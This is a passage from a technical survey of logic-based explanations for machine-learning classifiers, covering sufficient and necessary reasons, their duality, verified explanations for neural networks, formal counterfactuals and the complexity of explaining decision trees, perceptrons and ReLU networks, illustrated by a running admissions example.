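| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 | 9.39 | 2.89 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 0.85 | not finished | not finished |

Deletion took less than a second on average for every dataset. The hitting-set algorithm failed to finish on three of the twelve. On the other nine, the average reason contained 58 percent of the features with deletion and 53 percent with the hitting-set algorithm. That is a small gain for the extra time, and most later work on networks aims for a sufficient reason rather than a smallest one.

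They also returned to the congressional votes. For one Republican, the shortest reasons under the Bayesian classifier of Shih and colleagues have nine votes, while the reasons found for four neural networks have three to five. Ignatiev and colleagues suggested that the networks might generalize better. Both methods of finding reasons are exact, so the shorter reasons show only that the networks compute a different function, one that depends on fewer votes in this case.

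Images were much harder. The team trained networks to tell apart two digits from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Deletion took 53 seconds per image on average, and the reasons contained 64 percent of the pixels, or about 500. The hitting-set algorithm did not finish a single image in an hour. When deletion tried the pixels from the top left to the bottom right, it removed the top of the image and kept the bottom. Such reasons are logically correct but do little to explain why the network classified an image as a "3". Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave reasons that looked more sensible.

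### Reasons that hold near the input

The next gain in scale came from a weaker guarantee. Robustness verifiers search within a chosen distance ε of an input for an adversarial example, meaning a nearby input that gets a different class, or prove that there is none. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, defined a sufficient reason restricted to this neighbourhood: a minimal set of features that, when fixed, guarantees the decision for every input within distance ε. The deletion algorithm stays the same, but a robustness verifier does the checks.

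The sufficient reasons can depend heavily on the distance allowed, as the admissions example shows. Suppose the distance between two applicants is the number of features on which they differ. At distance 1, the only sufficient reason for admitting the applicant with all four qualities is the empty set, because the applicant would still be admitted after losing any one quality. At distance 2, the sufficient reasons are the same three as with no limit on distance.

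For real-valued features the change can be larger. Huang and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), all three features must be fixed if unfixed features may take any value. If the total change is at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ then cannot exceed 3. This shorter reason holds within that limit but does not rule out a different decision further away.

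They tested the method on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units. Earlier exact methods could handle about 20 units. But the networks have only five input features, so each explanation took five checks, each limited to 80 minutes.

If a check runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature, as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that a longer check would have removed. Most later methods for larger networks make this compromise.

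Around the same time, Wu and colleagues applied the approach to images with their tool VeriX, which frees the pixels one by one. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) measured its running time on digit images scaled from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels. The time rose steeply with image size because VeriX makes a separate query for every pixel. In tests from *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), VeriX did well on medical datasets but failed on most image tasks once the networks had 200 units per hidden layer.

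A successor, VeriX+, checks pixels in batches. If the whole batch can vary safely, one check frees all of its pixels. If not, the tool splits the batch in half and tries again. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) compared this strategy with checking pixels one at a time, using the same verifier on a network with 20 ReLU units. For MNIST images, batches cut the average time from 183 to 65 seconds and gave reasons of the same size, 71 pixels.

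### Explaining a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) makes each check faster instead of reducing the number of checks. It merges units that behave alike to form a smaller, abstract network, whose outputs are ranges guaranteed to contain the original network's outputs. If the range for the predicted class lies entirely above the ranges for the other classes, the original network must predict that class too. A sufficient set for the abstract network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

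The check on the abstract network can fail to confirm that a set of inputs is sufficient, because merging widens the output ranges. In the paper's simplified example, a network with three inputs predicts class 2. With inputs 2 and 3 fixed, the abstract network gives 12 to 28 for class 1 and 31 to 59 for class 2, so those two inputs are sufficient. With only input 3 fixed, the ranges are 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check is inconclusive. Undoing part of the merging narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that input 3 is sufficient by itself.

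The full algorithm applies this to every feature in turn, beginning with 10 percent of the original units. If the check fails, it runs the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample holds there, the feature must stay. Otherwise the abstraction was too coarse, so the algorithm restores another 10 percent of the units and repeats the check. Without time limits, it ends with the same sufficient reason as ordinary deletion.

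Bassan and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and on traffic signs (GTSRB). The sizes in the table are averages when the algorithms had to stop after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively:

| Dataset | Pixels per image | Time, deletion (s) | Time, abstraction (s) | Size at limit, deletion | Size at limit, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 208 | 122 | 409 | 204 |
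| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 1,024 | 23,504 | 10,235 | 502 | 231 |

The method roughly halves the time for traffic signs, but a single explanation still takes almost three hours. The neighbourhoods are also narrow, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB and 0.001 on CIFAR-10. In a separate MNIST test, the average reason grew from 59 pixels at a distance of 0.007 to 219 pixels at 0.012. Such an explanation is hard to interpret without knowing the distance, and nothing in the image determines what the distance should be.

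Their method showed a larger speed gain on TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft stay on course while taxiing. It took 36 seconds, compared with the 8,815 seconds they cite for VeriX. But they took the VeriX time from the original VeriX paper, so the gap also reflects differences in verifiers and computers.

Another way to save time is to move computation into training. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Bassan, Eliav and Gur train networks to output a sufficient set along with the class. Training alone cannot prove that a particular set is sufficient, so anyone who needs a guarantee still has to run a verifier. The verifier needs only one check to confirm sufficiency, whereas finding a reason by deletion takes one check per feature.

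### Larger networks, and weaker claims of minimality

Pixels that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. The applicant with all four qualities can lose W or G and still get in, but cannot lose both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding up bounds for individual pixels. It calculates a guaranteed lead of the predicted class over each rival, and the most that each pixel could reduce that lead. It can free any group of pixels whose maximum reductions add up to less than the lead, for every rival.

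Suppose the leads over two rivals are 10 and 20 points. Freeing pixel 1 could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8 points respectively, pixel 2 by up to 7 and 4, and pixel 3 by up to 3 and 3. The method first frees pixel 3, which could use up at most 30% of either lead, the smallest maximum of the three pixels. It then frees pixel 1, whose maximum is 40%. Freeing pixel 2 as well could reduce the first lead by a total of 12 points, more than the 10 available, so pixel 2 stays fixed. After each round, the method recalculates the bounds over the inputs that are still possible, which often lets it free more pixels.

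On a convolutional network for traffic signs, *FAME*, by Boumazouza and colleagues, obtained sets averaging 322 inputs in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and returned sets averaging 338. On ResNet-2B, a network with two residual blocks trained on CIFAR-10, exact methods ran out of time or memory, but *FAME* finished every image, in about 32 minutes on average. The paper reports that it freed an average of 476 pixels after the main stage and 241 with the full procedure, although the later steps should only free more. Perhaps the averages cover different images. By either figure, more than half of the 1,024 pixels remain in the explanation.

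These sets are guaranteed to be sufficient within the neighbourhood, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds. An exact check might show that another pixel can be dropped when this cannot be proved using the bounds alone. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, so they are likely to miss more of these removable pixels as networks grow.

The largest network with a stated size in this line of work is a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma and colleagues first applied ordinary deletion to it, with a limit of 60 seconds per check. On MNIST, this took about four hours per image and kept 452 of 784 pixels. No check found a counterexample, and all 452 pixels were kept because the verifier timed out, so there was no evidence that any of them mattered.

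They therefore divided the features into those that the verifier proves can vary together, those for which it finds a counterexample, and those for which it reaches no conclusion. Later checks allow the inconclusive features to vary too, which makes counterexamples easier to find. With this change, an MNIST image took 74 minutes. The set was slightly larger, at 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample. On CIFAR-10, the time fell from about seven hours to under two.

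The second and third groups together still form a sufficient set. But a counterexample in this scheme may also depend on changes to the inconclusive pixels, so it does not prove that the pixel in question belongs to a minimal reason. The results for this network are averages over only three images per dataset. The network was also trained with a method designed to make robustness provable, so an ordinary network of the same size could well be harder to explain.

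Their tool, FaVeX, also speeds up ordinary deletion on small networks by up to 16 times. Verifiers often split a problem in two, according to whether a particular ReLU unit's input is positive or negative, and then split again. Consecutive checks differ by only one or a few features, so FaVeX reuses the splits from the previous check. It also looks for new counterexamples near the most promising input from the last search.

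*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) reports times under 70 seconds for several deeper architectures on MNIST, including ResNet and Inception models. But these times are for a different, targeted kind of explanation, so they cannot be compared with times for sufficient reasons.

Some groups still work on the original definition, where the free features can take any value in their range. *Slice and Explain* (2026) divides the input domain into parts, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) uses bounds to simplify the constraints before the solver starts.

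Others change the model. A neural additive model passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results, much as naive Bayes adds up contributions to the log odds. The method in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) needs only a logarithmic number of verification queries, each on one of the small networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends exact smallest reasons to models in which several features can share a small network. Sharing makes the models more accurate, but finding a smallest reason becomes Σ2P-hard even when the number of features that can interact is fixed. The same paper reports that, as of November 2026, verifiers still could not handle state-of-the-art networks.

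### Language models

Language has received much less attention than images. Bassan and colleagues ran one test on safeNLP, a small medical safety benchmark and the only language dataset in the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Explanations took about 0.7 seconds to compute and had between six and seven features on average. Abstraction made little difference because the network has few nonlinear units. The guarantee covers small changes to a numerical representation of the sentence, so it does not necessarily cover every replacement of one word by another.

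No published method appears to have produced a sufficient reason for the output of a large language model. The obstacle is verifying that a candidate reason is sufficient. *BEAVER* (2025) notes that most researchers consider sound verification infeasible at this scale, but shows that one can verify a model's output distribution down to a chosen probability, for example to find out whether the model can produce a harmful response. This does not identify which parts of a prompt guarantee a given answer.

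## Necessary reasons and their duality with sufficient reasons, 2020 to 2026

Someone rejected by a classifier usually wants to know what would have changed the decision, which a sufficient reason does not directly show. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) distinguished sufficient reasons, which explain why the classifier chose a class, from what they call contrastive explanations, which explain why it did not choose another. They also proved that the full set of either kind of explanation determines the full set of the other.

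### The "why not?" question

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to produce a different class while all other features keep their values. Formally, let τ be the set of the instance's feature values. A subset ρ of τ is a contrastive explanation if τ without ρ no longer entails the decision, but τ without any proper subset of ρ still does. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, introduced the name "necessary reason" for the same sets, starting from a different definition.

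The applicant with all four qualities has five necessary reasons: WF, WE, WG, FG and EG. Two of them are easy to check against the admissions table:

- **WF.** An applicant with only the exam and the GPA scores 0.1438, so the classifier rejects them. Losing work experience alone gives 0.6105 and losing first-time status alone gives 0.9732, so it takes both changes to overturn the admission.
- **EG.** An applicant with only work experience and a first application scores 0.2552, which is a rejection. Losing the exam alone gives 0.9890 and losing the GPA alone gives 0.5642.

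FE is not on the list because an applicant who loses both F and E still scores 0.9057. The rejected applicant from earlier, who has W and F but neither E nor G, has two single-feature necessary reasons, E and G.

Finding one necessary reason works like the deletion algorithm in reverse. It starts with every feature free to vary, fixes one feature at a time at its original value, and uses a solver to check whether the class can still change. For the applicant with all four qualities, rejection is still possible after fixing W and then F, so both stay fixed. Fixing E as well would leave only G free, and losing the GPA alone does not lead to rejection, so E must stay free. By the same reasoning, G must too. After four checks, the result is EG. The solver queries are the same kind as before, so any model encoding that can be used to find sufficient reasons can also be used to find necessary ones.

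### Why each kind of reason determines the other

By the duality theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues, the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its necessary reasons, and vice versa. For example, the sufficient reason WG hits all five necessary reasons, because W is in WF, WE and WG, and G is in FG and EG. It is minimal because neither W nor G alone hits all five.

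To see why the theorem holds, suppose the features in a set S are held fixed. If S shares no feature with some necessary reason, every feature in that reason can still vary, and changing them can overturn the decision, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some change to the other features overturns the decision, and the changed features must include a necessary reason that shares no feature with S. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the necessary reasons, and the minimal ones are the sufficient reasons. The proof of the other half is similar. Changing a set of features can overturn the decision only if the set includes a feature from every sufficient reason, since any sufficient reason left unchanged would guarantee the old class.

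The paper derives the theorem from Reiter's work on fault diagnosis. The instance's values contradict the claim that the classifier assigns it a different class, just as observations of a faulty device contradict the assumption that all its components work. A sufficient reason corresponds to a minimal conflict set, and a necessary reason corresponds to a diagnosis.

The theorem is also useful for checking explanations found by hand. In the paper's running example, a decision tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. It predicts "skip" for long texts and for short follow-ups by unknown authors, and "read" for everything else. For a short text by a known author that starts a new thread, the paper gives "short and new thread" as the only sufficient reason, but omits a second one, "short and known author". By the theorem, if the first were the only sufficient reason, a change of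 thread alone would be a necessary reason. But the tree still predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author.

The hitting-set search for a smallest sufficient reason uses half of the duality. The sets {E, G} and {W, F}, which it collected from counterexamples in the run described earlier, are two of the five necessary reasons. The search can list all the reasons of both kinds if it continues after its first success, shrinks each counterexample to a necessary reason, and excludes the sufficient reasons already found.

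### The complete reason

A decision can have hundreds of thousands of sufficient reasons, so a compact summary is useful. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) defined the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For the applicant with all four qualities, the complete reason is WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG, the same formula as the classifier. For an applicant who lacks only the GPA, it is WFE.

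The prime implicants of the complete reason are the sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji defined necessary reasons as its prime implicates, and proved that these always contain the same features as the contrastive explanations of Ignatiev and colleagues. The prime implicates must be those of the complete reason, not those of the classifier. The two sets are the same for the applicant with all four qualities, but they differ for the applicant who lacks only the GPA, whose complete reason, WFE, has the prime implicates W, F and E. In the table, losing any one of these three qualities drops that applicant to 0.0060, 0.1218 or 0.2552.

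Darwiche and Hirth showed how to compute the complete reason without listing any sufficient reasons. The classifier must first be in the form of a Decision-DNNF circuit, the family of compiled forms that includes decision trees and ordered decision diagrams. In such a circuit, every "or" is a test of one feature, with one option for each value. The admissions diagram becomes

(W ∧ A) ∨ (¬W ∧ B), where A = G ∨ (¬G ∧ FE) and B = G ∧ FE.

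The method then has two steps:

1. **Consensus.** Add a third option to each test, which applies when both branches lead to the positive class. At the top, this adds A ∧ B. The test inside A gains the option FE. The function stays the same, because a test does not matter when both of its branches give the same result.
2. **Filtering.** Replace every literal that disagrees with the instance by "false". For the applicant with all four qualities, this removes the options with ¬W and ¬G. A becomes G ∨ FE, and the whole circuit becomes W(G ∨ FE) ∨ FEG.

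This expands to WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG, as it should. Filtering without the first step would leave only WG, which describes the path this applicant takes through the diagram, and would lose the other two reasons.

Each step takes one pass over the circuit, so the time is linear in the circuit's size, however many reasons there are. In the earlier example with 21 positive features, any 11 of which are sufficient, each of the diagram's 121 tests becomes one "or" gate and three "and" gates. Fewer than 500 gates therefore represent all 352,716 sufficient reasons. Explaining a negative decision requires a circuit for the negated function, which is easy to derive from an ordered decision diagram but can take much more computation for Decision-DNNF circuits in general.

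In the filtered circuit, each feature appears with only one sign, which makes many questions quick to answer. Darwiche and Hirth use the circuit to evaluate statements of the form "the decision would stand even if ..., because ...". For example, the classifier would admit the applicant with all four qualities even if they failed the exam, because they have work experience and the GPA. The circuit can also be used to test whether a decision is biased.

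Darwiche and Ji found that the same kind of circuit makes the shortest necessary reasons easy to compute. For decision trees and decision graphs, their formula directly produces the complete reason, which for this applicant is (G ∨ FE)(W ∨ FEG). The length of the shortest prime implicate follows from three rules. A single literal has length 1, an "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and an "or" takes their sum, provided the parts share no features. FE and FEG therefore each have length 1, and each bracket has length 2. The minimum of the two brackets is 2, so overturning this admission takes at least two changes. A further pass lists all the shortest necessary reasons in time proportional to their number multiplied by the size of the circuit. Finding even one shortest sufficient reason from the same circuit is a hard problem.

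In a decision tree, the leaves of the other classes also give all the necessary reasons for a decision. For each such leaf, there is a set of features on which the instance departs from the path to it, and the minimal sets are the necessary reasons. The admissions tree has five "reject" leaves. The path to one of them requires the GPA, an earlier application and no work experience, so the applicant with all four qualities differs from it on W and F. The five leaves yield the five necessary reasons. A tree's decision therefore has at most as many necessary reasons as there are leaves of other classes, although it can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. Deriving the sufficient reasons from the necessary ones is the hitting-set problem, which is why listing all the sufficient reasons is hard even for trees.

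### Necessary features and relevant features

A necessary reason is easy to confuse with a necessary feature. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature as necessary for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason, relevant if it belongs to at least one, and irrelevant if it belongs to none. For the applicant with all four qualities, every feature is relevant and none is necessary. W, F and E are all necessary and G is irrelevant for the applicant who lacks only the GPA. The term "necessary reason" also has a narrower meaning in Darwiche and Hirth's 2020 paper, where it refers to the only sufficient reason for a decision.

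By the duality theorem, a feature is necessary exactly when it forms a necessary reason on its own, and relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one necessary reason. Changing one necessary feature therefore overturns the decision if everything else stays the same, but changing two may not. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of the classifier XYZ ∨ ¬X¬YZ and an instance where all three features are positive. Each feature is necessary, but flipping both X and Y leaves the decision unchanged, although the reason for it is different.

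Huang and colleagues showed that a feature is necessary exactly when all the other features together are not sufficient, so testing for necessity takes a single check. If the other features are sufficient, some sufficient reason omits this one. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, pointed out that the check is easy for any model with yes/no features, including neural networks. With the other features fixed, only one other input is possible, so one can flip the feature and run the model again. A real-valued feature has infinitely many alternatives, so one cannot try them all.

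Relevance is harder to test, because it may require a search through many sufficient reasons. It is in P for decision trees, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended this to trees with numerical features. But Huang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard for monotone classifiers, even though sufficiency is very simple to check for them. They translate a logical formula into a classifier with two features for each variable x, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false", plus an extra feature t. The classifier outputs 1 if both features of some pair are positive, or if t is positive and the other features satisfy the formula. When every feature is positive, each pair is a sufficient reason. A sufficient reason that includes t cannot contain a whole pair, since t would then be superfluous. It therefore contains at most one feature from each pair, which amounts to a consistent assignment of truth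 values, and that assignment must satisfy the formula. So t is relevant exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

| Model | Is a feature necessary? (yes/no features) | Is a feature relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | in P | in P |
| Free binary decision diagrams | in P | NP-complete |
| Monotone classifiers | in P | NP-complete |
| "Or of ands" formulas | in P | Σ2P-hard |
| Random forests, boosted trees, neural networks | in P | in Σ2P |

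In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, necessary reasons correlated strongly with the scores from SHAP, one of the most popular tools for giving each feature a numerical score. But Capdevielle and Cifuentes note that such scores can be non-zero for an irrelevant feature and zero for a relevant one.

### More than two values, more than two classes

When features have only two values, each can change in only one way, so changing every feature in a necessary reason always overturns the decision if the rest stay fixed. When features have more values, some changes overturn the decision and others do not. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant with a low SAT score and a medium GPA who failed both the essay and the interview. The GPA and the essay together form one necessary reason for the rejection. Passing the essay and raising the GPA to high leads to admission, but passing the essay and lowering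 the GPA to low does not. In the second case the classifier rejects the applicant for a different reason, because the unchanged SAT score and failed interview do not guarantee rejection on their own.

Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, refined the definition to remove this ambiguity. Their example is Susan, who is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A, and whom a classifier labels as susceptible to a disease. One necessary reason is her age. The other is her weight together with her blood type, which can change in six ways:

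| New weight | Blood type B | Blood type AB | Blood type O |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | susceptible | not susceptible | not susceptible |
| underweight | susceptible | susceptible | not susceptible |

Only three of the six changes overturn the decision. A general necessary reason gives each of its features a set of values that includes the instance's own value. Moving all of these features outside their sets must always change the class. The sets are as small as possible, so that the reason covers as many changes as possible, and no smaller group of features may do the same job. Weight and blood type yield two general necessary reasons for Susan:

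- Her weight is "over", or her blood type is A, B or AB. To violate this, she must have blood type O and a weight that is normal or under.
- Her weight is "over" or "under", or her blood type is A or B. To violate this, she must have a normal weight and blood type AB or O.

Together, these cover exactly the three changes that alter the label. A second classifier in the paper has the same ordinary necessary reasons for Susan, but its label changes only if she is underweight and has blood type B or AB. The general necessary reasons therefore distinguish the two classifiers, while the ordinary ones do not. The general sufficient reasons also differ between the two.

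A similar problem arises with more than two classes, because a change may lead to a class other than the one the person wanted. Darwiche and Ji therefore explain why the instance is not in the desired class. In their example, an instance with two yes/no features is in class 2. Flipping the first feature leads to class 1 and flipping the second leads to class 3. Both feature values are therefore necessary reasons for class 2, but only the second explains why the instance is not in class 3.

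In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) explain why two similar cases turned out differently. They give a formula for each case and a formula that both cases share, keeping the overall length as short as possible and putting as much as possible in the shared part. Suppose two first-time applicants have work experience but no GPA, and only one of them passed the exam. The shared part is WF¬G, and the separate formulas are E for the admitted applicant and ¬E for the rejected one. The shared part is needed because the exam result alone doesn't determine either decision. Finding such an explanation is Σ2P-complete in general, and therefore harder than finding a single necessary reason.

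### Counterfactuals that guarantee a change

Even with yes/no features, a necessary reason guarantees a new decision only if nothing else changes. The rejected applicant from the earlier example has work experience and is applying for the first time, but has neither the exam nor the GPA. Because the exam is a necessary reason, this applicant might pass it and apply again. But they would no longer be a first-time applicant, and with only work experience and the exam they would score 0.1218 and be rejected again. If they had raised their GPA instead, they would score 0.9057 on the second attempt. The exam (E) and the GPA (G) are both necessary reasons, and the definition does not distinguish between them.

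Philosophers usually define counterfactuals more strictly. In the accounts of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applied this idea to classifiers using a logic of necessity and possibility. The closest worlds are the instances that differ from the original on the fewest features. Selected features are a sufficient reason if the class must stay the same when they do. They are a necessary reason if the class can differ when all the other features stay the same.

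Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, turned the closest-world definition into an explanation: a list of all the closest instances with a different class, joined by "or". For the rejected applicant, it reduces to "E or G". But the list can be exponentially long, so they also proposed a more compact form, the conjunctive counterfactual. It has three parts:

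- a minimal set of features to change;
- a witness, which is an instance from a different class that matches the original on all the other features and so supplies the new values;
- a support, which is a set of other features that must keep their original values.

Every instance that has the witness's values on the changed features and the original values on the support must have a different class from the original, whatever values the remaining features take. The definition can also require a particular new class.

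For the rejected applicant, changing G has the support W, because the classifier admits them with the GPA and work experience whatever the values of F and E. Changing E has the support W and F, which shows that the exam helps only if this is still a first application.

The features to change are always exactly those of a necessary reason. This is because the support can, at worst, contain every other feature, and the guarantee then covers only the witness itself. What makes a conjunctive counterfactual informative is therefore a small support. The paper's algorithm finds one by combining the two familiar searches:

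1. Find a necessary reason and its witness. For the rejected applicant and the order W, F, E, G, this gives G and the applicant with W, F and G.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the witness's class. Here it is WG.
3. Remove the changed features from that sufficient reason. The rest, W, is the support.

The second step does not need to test the changed features, because every sufficient reason for the witness contains all of them. If a sufficient reason omitted one, that feature could return to its original value without affecting the new class, so a smaller change would have been enough. The number of solver queries therefore grows only linearly with the number of features, although each query can still be hard.

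Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features, using boosted trees and small ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. For the boosted trees, it took an average of 2.1 seconds per prediction and always finished. Listing all the closest instances reached the five-minute limit in 428 cases. When the listing finished, it found 118 closest instances on average and at most 17,697.

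They also compared the method with three tools that return a single changed instance with no guarantee beyond it. The averages for the tools' changed features cover only the cases where the tool found a valid change:

| Method | Features changed, trees | Time, trees (s) | Features changed, networks | Time, networks (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive counterfactual | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
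| DiCE | 2.31 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 5.52 | 9.84 | 27.55 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.59 | 41.13 | 20.12 | 4.16 |

DiCE changes almost as few features and is faster on trees, so the main advantage over it is the guarantee. The guarantee is more useful for the boosted trees, where the changed features and the support together average 10 features in datasets that average 27. For the networks they average 23, so the guarantee usually leaves only a few features free to vary. The paper suggests choosing a witness further from the decision boundary, which can reduce the support.

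## Comparing model types by the cost of explaining them, 2020

Researchers often say that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but for a long time they had no formal way to test the claim. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed testing it by comparing the computational complexity of answering questions about each type of model's decisions.

Their definition compares classes of models on one question at a time. One class is strictly more "c-interpretable" than another (the "c" is for complexity) if the question belongs to some complexity class for the first and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. For example, if a question is in P for decision trees and NP-hard for neural networks, then trees are more c-interpretable with respect to that question. Every such ranking depends on the usual assumptions about which complexity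 classes differ, such as P ≠ NP.

### Four questions and three kinds of model

Barceló and colleagues studied four questions about a classifier with yes/no features.

- **Minimum change required.** Can changing at most k features alter the decision?
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** Is there a sufficient set with at most k features?
- **Checking a sufficient set.** Does a given set of feature values guarantee the decision?
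- **Counting completions.** If only some features are fixed, how many completions does the classifier put in the positive class?

They then determined the complexity of each question for free binary decision diagrams, perceptrons and multilayer ReLU networks:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ2P-complete |
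| Checking a sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Decision diagrams are easier to explain than networks on every question. Perceptrons are easier to explain than networks on three questions and equally hard on counting. Neither diagrams nor perceptrons are easier overall, since finding smallest reasons is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for diagrams.

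### Why diagrams make counting easy

For a decision diagram, one pass from the leaves to the root is enough to count completions. The five-test admissions diagram tests W and then G, and goes on to a shared pair of tests, F and E, when only one of W and G is positive. The pass works out what share of the possible applicants at each test will get in:

1. At E, half of them pass the exam, so the share is 1/2.
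2. At F, half go on to E and the rest are out, so the share is 1/4.
3. At the G test for applicants with work experience, half get in at once and half go on to F. The share is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 5/8.
4. At the other G test, half go on to F and half are out, which gives 1/8.
5. At W, the average of 5/8 and 1/8 is 3/8, or six of the sixteen possible applicants.

A similar pass finds the minimum change required, with each test now storing the fewest changes that lead from there to the other class. For the applicant with all four qualities, E and F each store 1. The G test for applicants with work experience stores 2, because losing the GPA only leads to F, where rejection takes one more change. The other G test stores 1. At W, keeping work experience leaves two changes to make, and losing it is one change that leaves one more, so overturning the admission takes two changes either way.

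Both passes rely on the rule that no path tests the same feature twice. Without it, a path could require a feature to be both positive and negative, and the pass would count applicants who cannot exist.

### Why sorting works for a perceptron

Each feature of a perceptron adds its own amount to the total, so sorting the features by importance leads to a smallest sufficient reason, as it does for naive Bayes. The admissions perceptron admits an applicant when 2W + F + E + 2G is at least 4. The rejected applicant from earlier, who has only W and F, scores 3.

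To find the smallest reason for this rejection, the algorithm starts with no features fixed, so the total could be as high as 6. Fixing G at − lowers this maximum by 2, and fixing E at − lowers it by 1. Fixing W or F at + doesn't lower it, because those values already favour admission. The algorithm therefore fixes G first, which lowers the maximum to 4, still enough for admission. Fixing E as well lowers it to 3, which is too low for admission, so ¬E¬G guarantees rejection and no single feature does.

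The proof that sorting always works uses an exchange argument. Suppose some set of k features is sufficient but does not consist of the k most important ones. Replacing one of its less important features with a more important one that it lacks keeps the set sufficient, because the new feature contributes at least as much towards the decision, whatever the other features in the set are. Repeating this produces the top k features, so they are also sufficient.

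Negative weights affect only the order of the features. In an example from the paper, the weights are 3, −5 and −2, and the instance has the values 1, 0 and 1. For a positive decision, the features have importance 3, 5 and −2. The second feature comes first even though its value is 0, because changing it to 1 would lower the score by 5.

Sorting also gives the minimum change required. The applicant with all four qualities has a total of 6. Losing W leaves 4, which is still enough, but losing G as well leaves 2, which is not.

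Counting is harder because it depends on how many combinations of weights reach the cut-off. Barceló and colleagues reduce a counting version of the knapsack problem to it, in which the task is to count the selections of weighted items that fit in a bag of limited capacity. With items of weight 2, 1, 1 and 2 and a bag that holds 3, ten selections fit, one for each of the ten applicants whom the admissions classifier rejects.

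But this difficulty arises only with very large weights. When the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can count how many combinations produce each total, updating the counts one feature at a time. For the admissions perceptron, the final counts for totals from 0 to 6 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the last three add up to the six applicants who get in. The algorithm keeps one count for each possible total, so the list becomes too long only when the weights have many digits. Even then, a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage.

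Neither shortcut works for ReLU networks in general. Exact counting is still #P-complete with small weights, and no fast algorithm can approximate the count well unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. So counting is much easier for perceptrons in practice, although the table gives the same complexity for both.

### Why the shortest reason is hard to find in a tree

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is the only hard question for decision diagrams, and it is NP-complete even for decision trees. The deletion algorithm quickly finds a sufficient reason for a tree's decision, but not necessarily a smallest one.

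Deletion takes little computation because it requires only one quick check per feature and no comparison of alternatives. A search for the fewest features must also consider sets such as FEG and WG, where deleting features from one cannot produce the other. With 40 features, deletion requires 40 checks, but there are 847,660,528 possible sets of ten features.

The difference in length can be large. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if the first of 40 features is positive or if the other 39 all are. A tree with 40 tests can represent it. If all 40 features are positive, the first one is a sufficient reason by itself. But if deletion starts by dropping that feature, it ends with the other 39. Dropping any other feature first leads to the short reason, so a good order solves the problem in this case. The NP-completeness result implies that no fast rule for choosing the order works for every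 tree, unless P equals NP.

The proof starts from a problem about points connected by arrows that never form a loop. A set of points is dominating if every point outside it receives an arrow from a point inside it. Deciding whether there is a dominating set of at most k points is NP-complete. For example, with the arrows p → q → r, a dominating set must include p because p receives no arrow. The point q receives an arrow from p, but the set must also include either q or r, since r receives an arrow only from q. The smallest dominating sets are therefore {p, q} and {p, r}.

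Barceló and colleagues turn each point into a yes/no feature and build a tree that tests the points in reverse order:

1. Test r. If it is negative, test q, and output "yes" only if q is positive.
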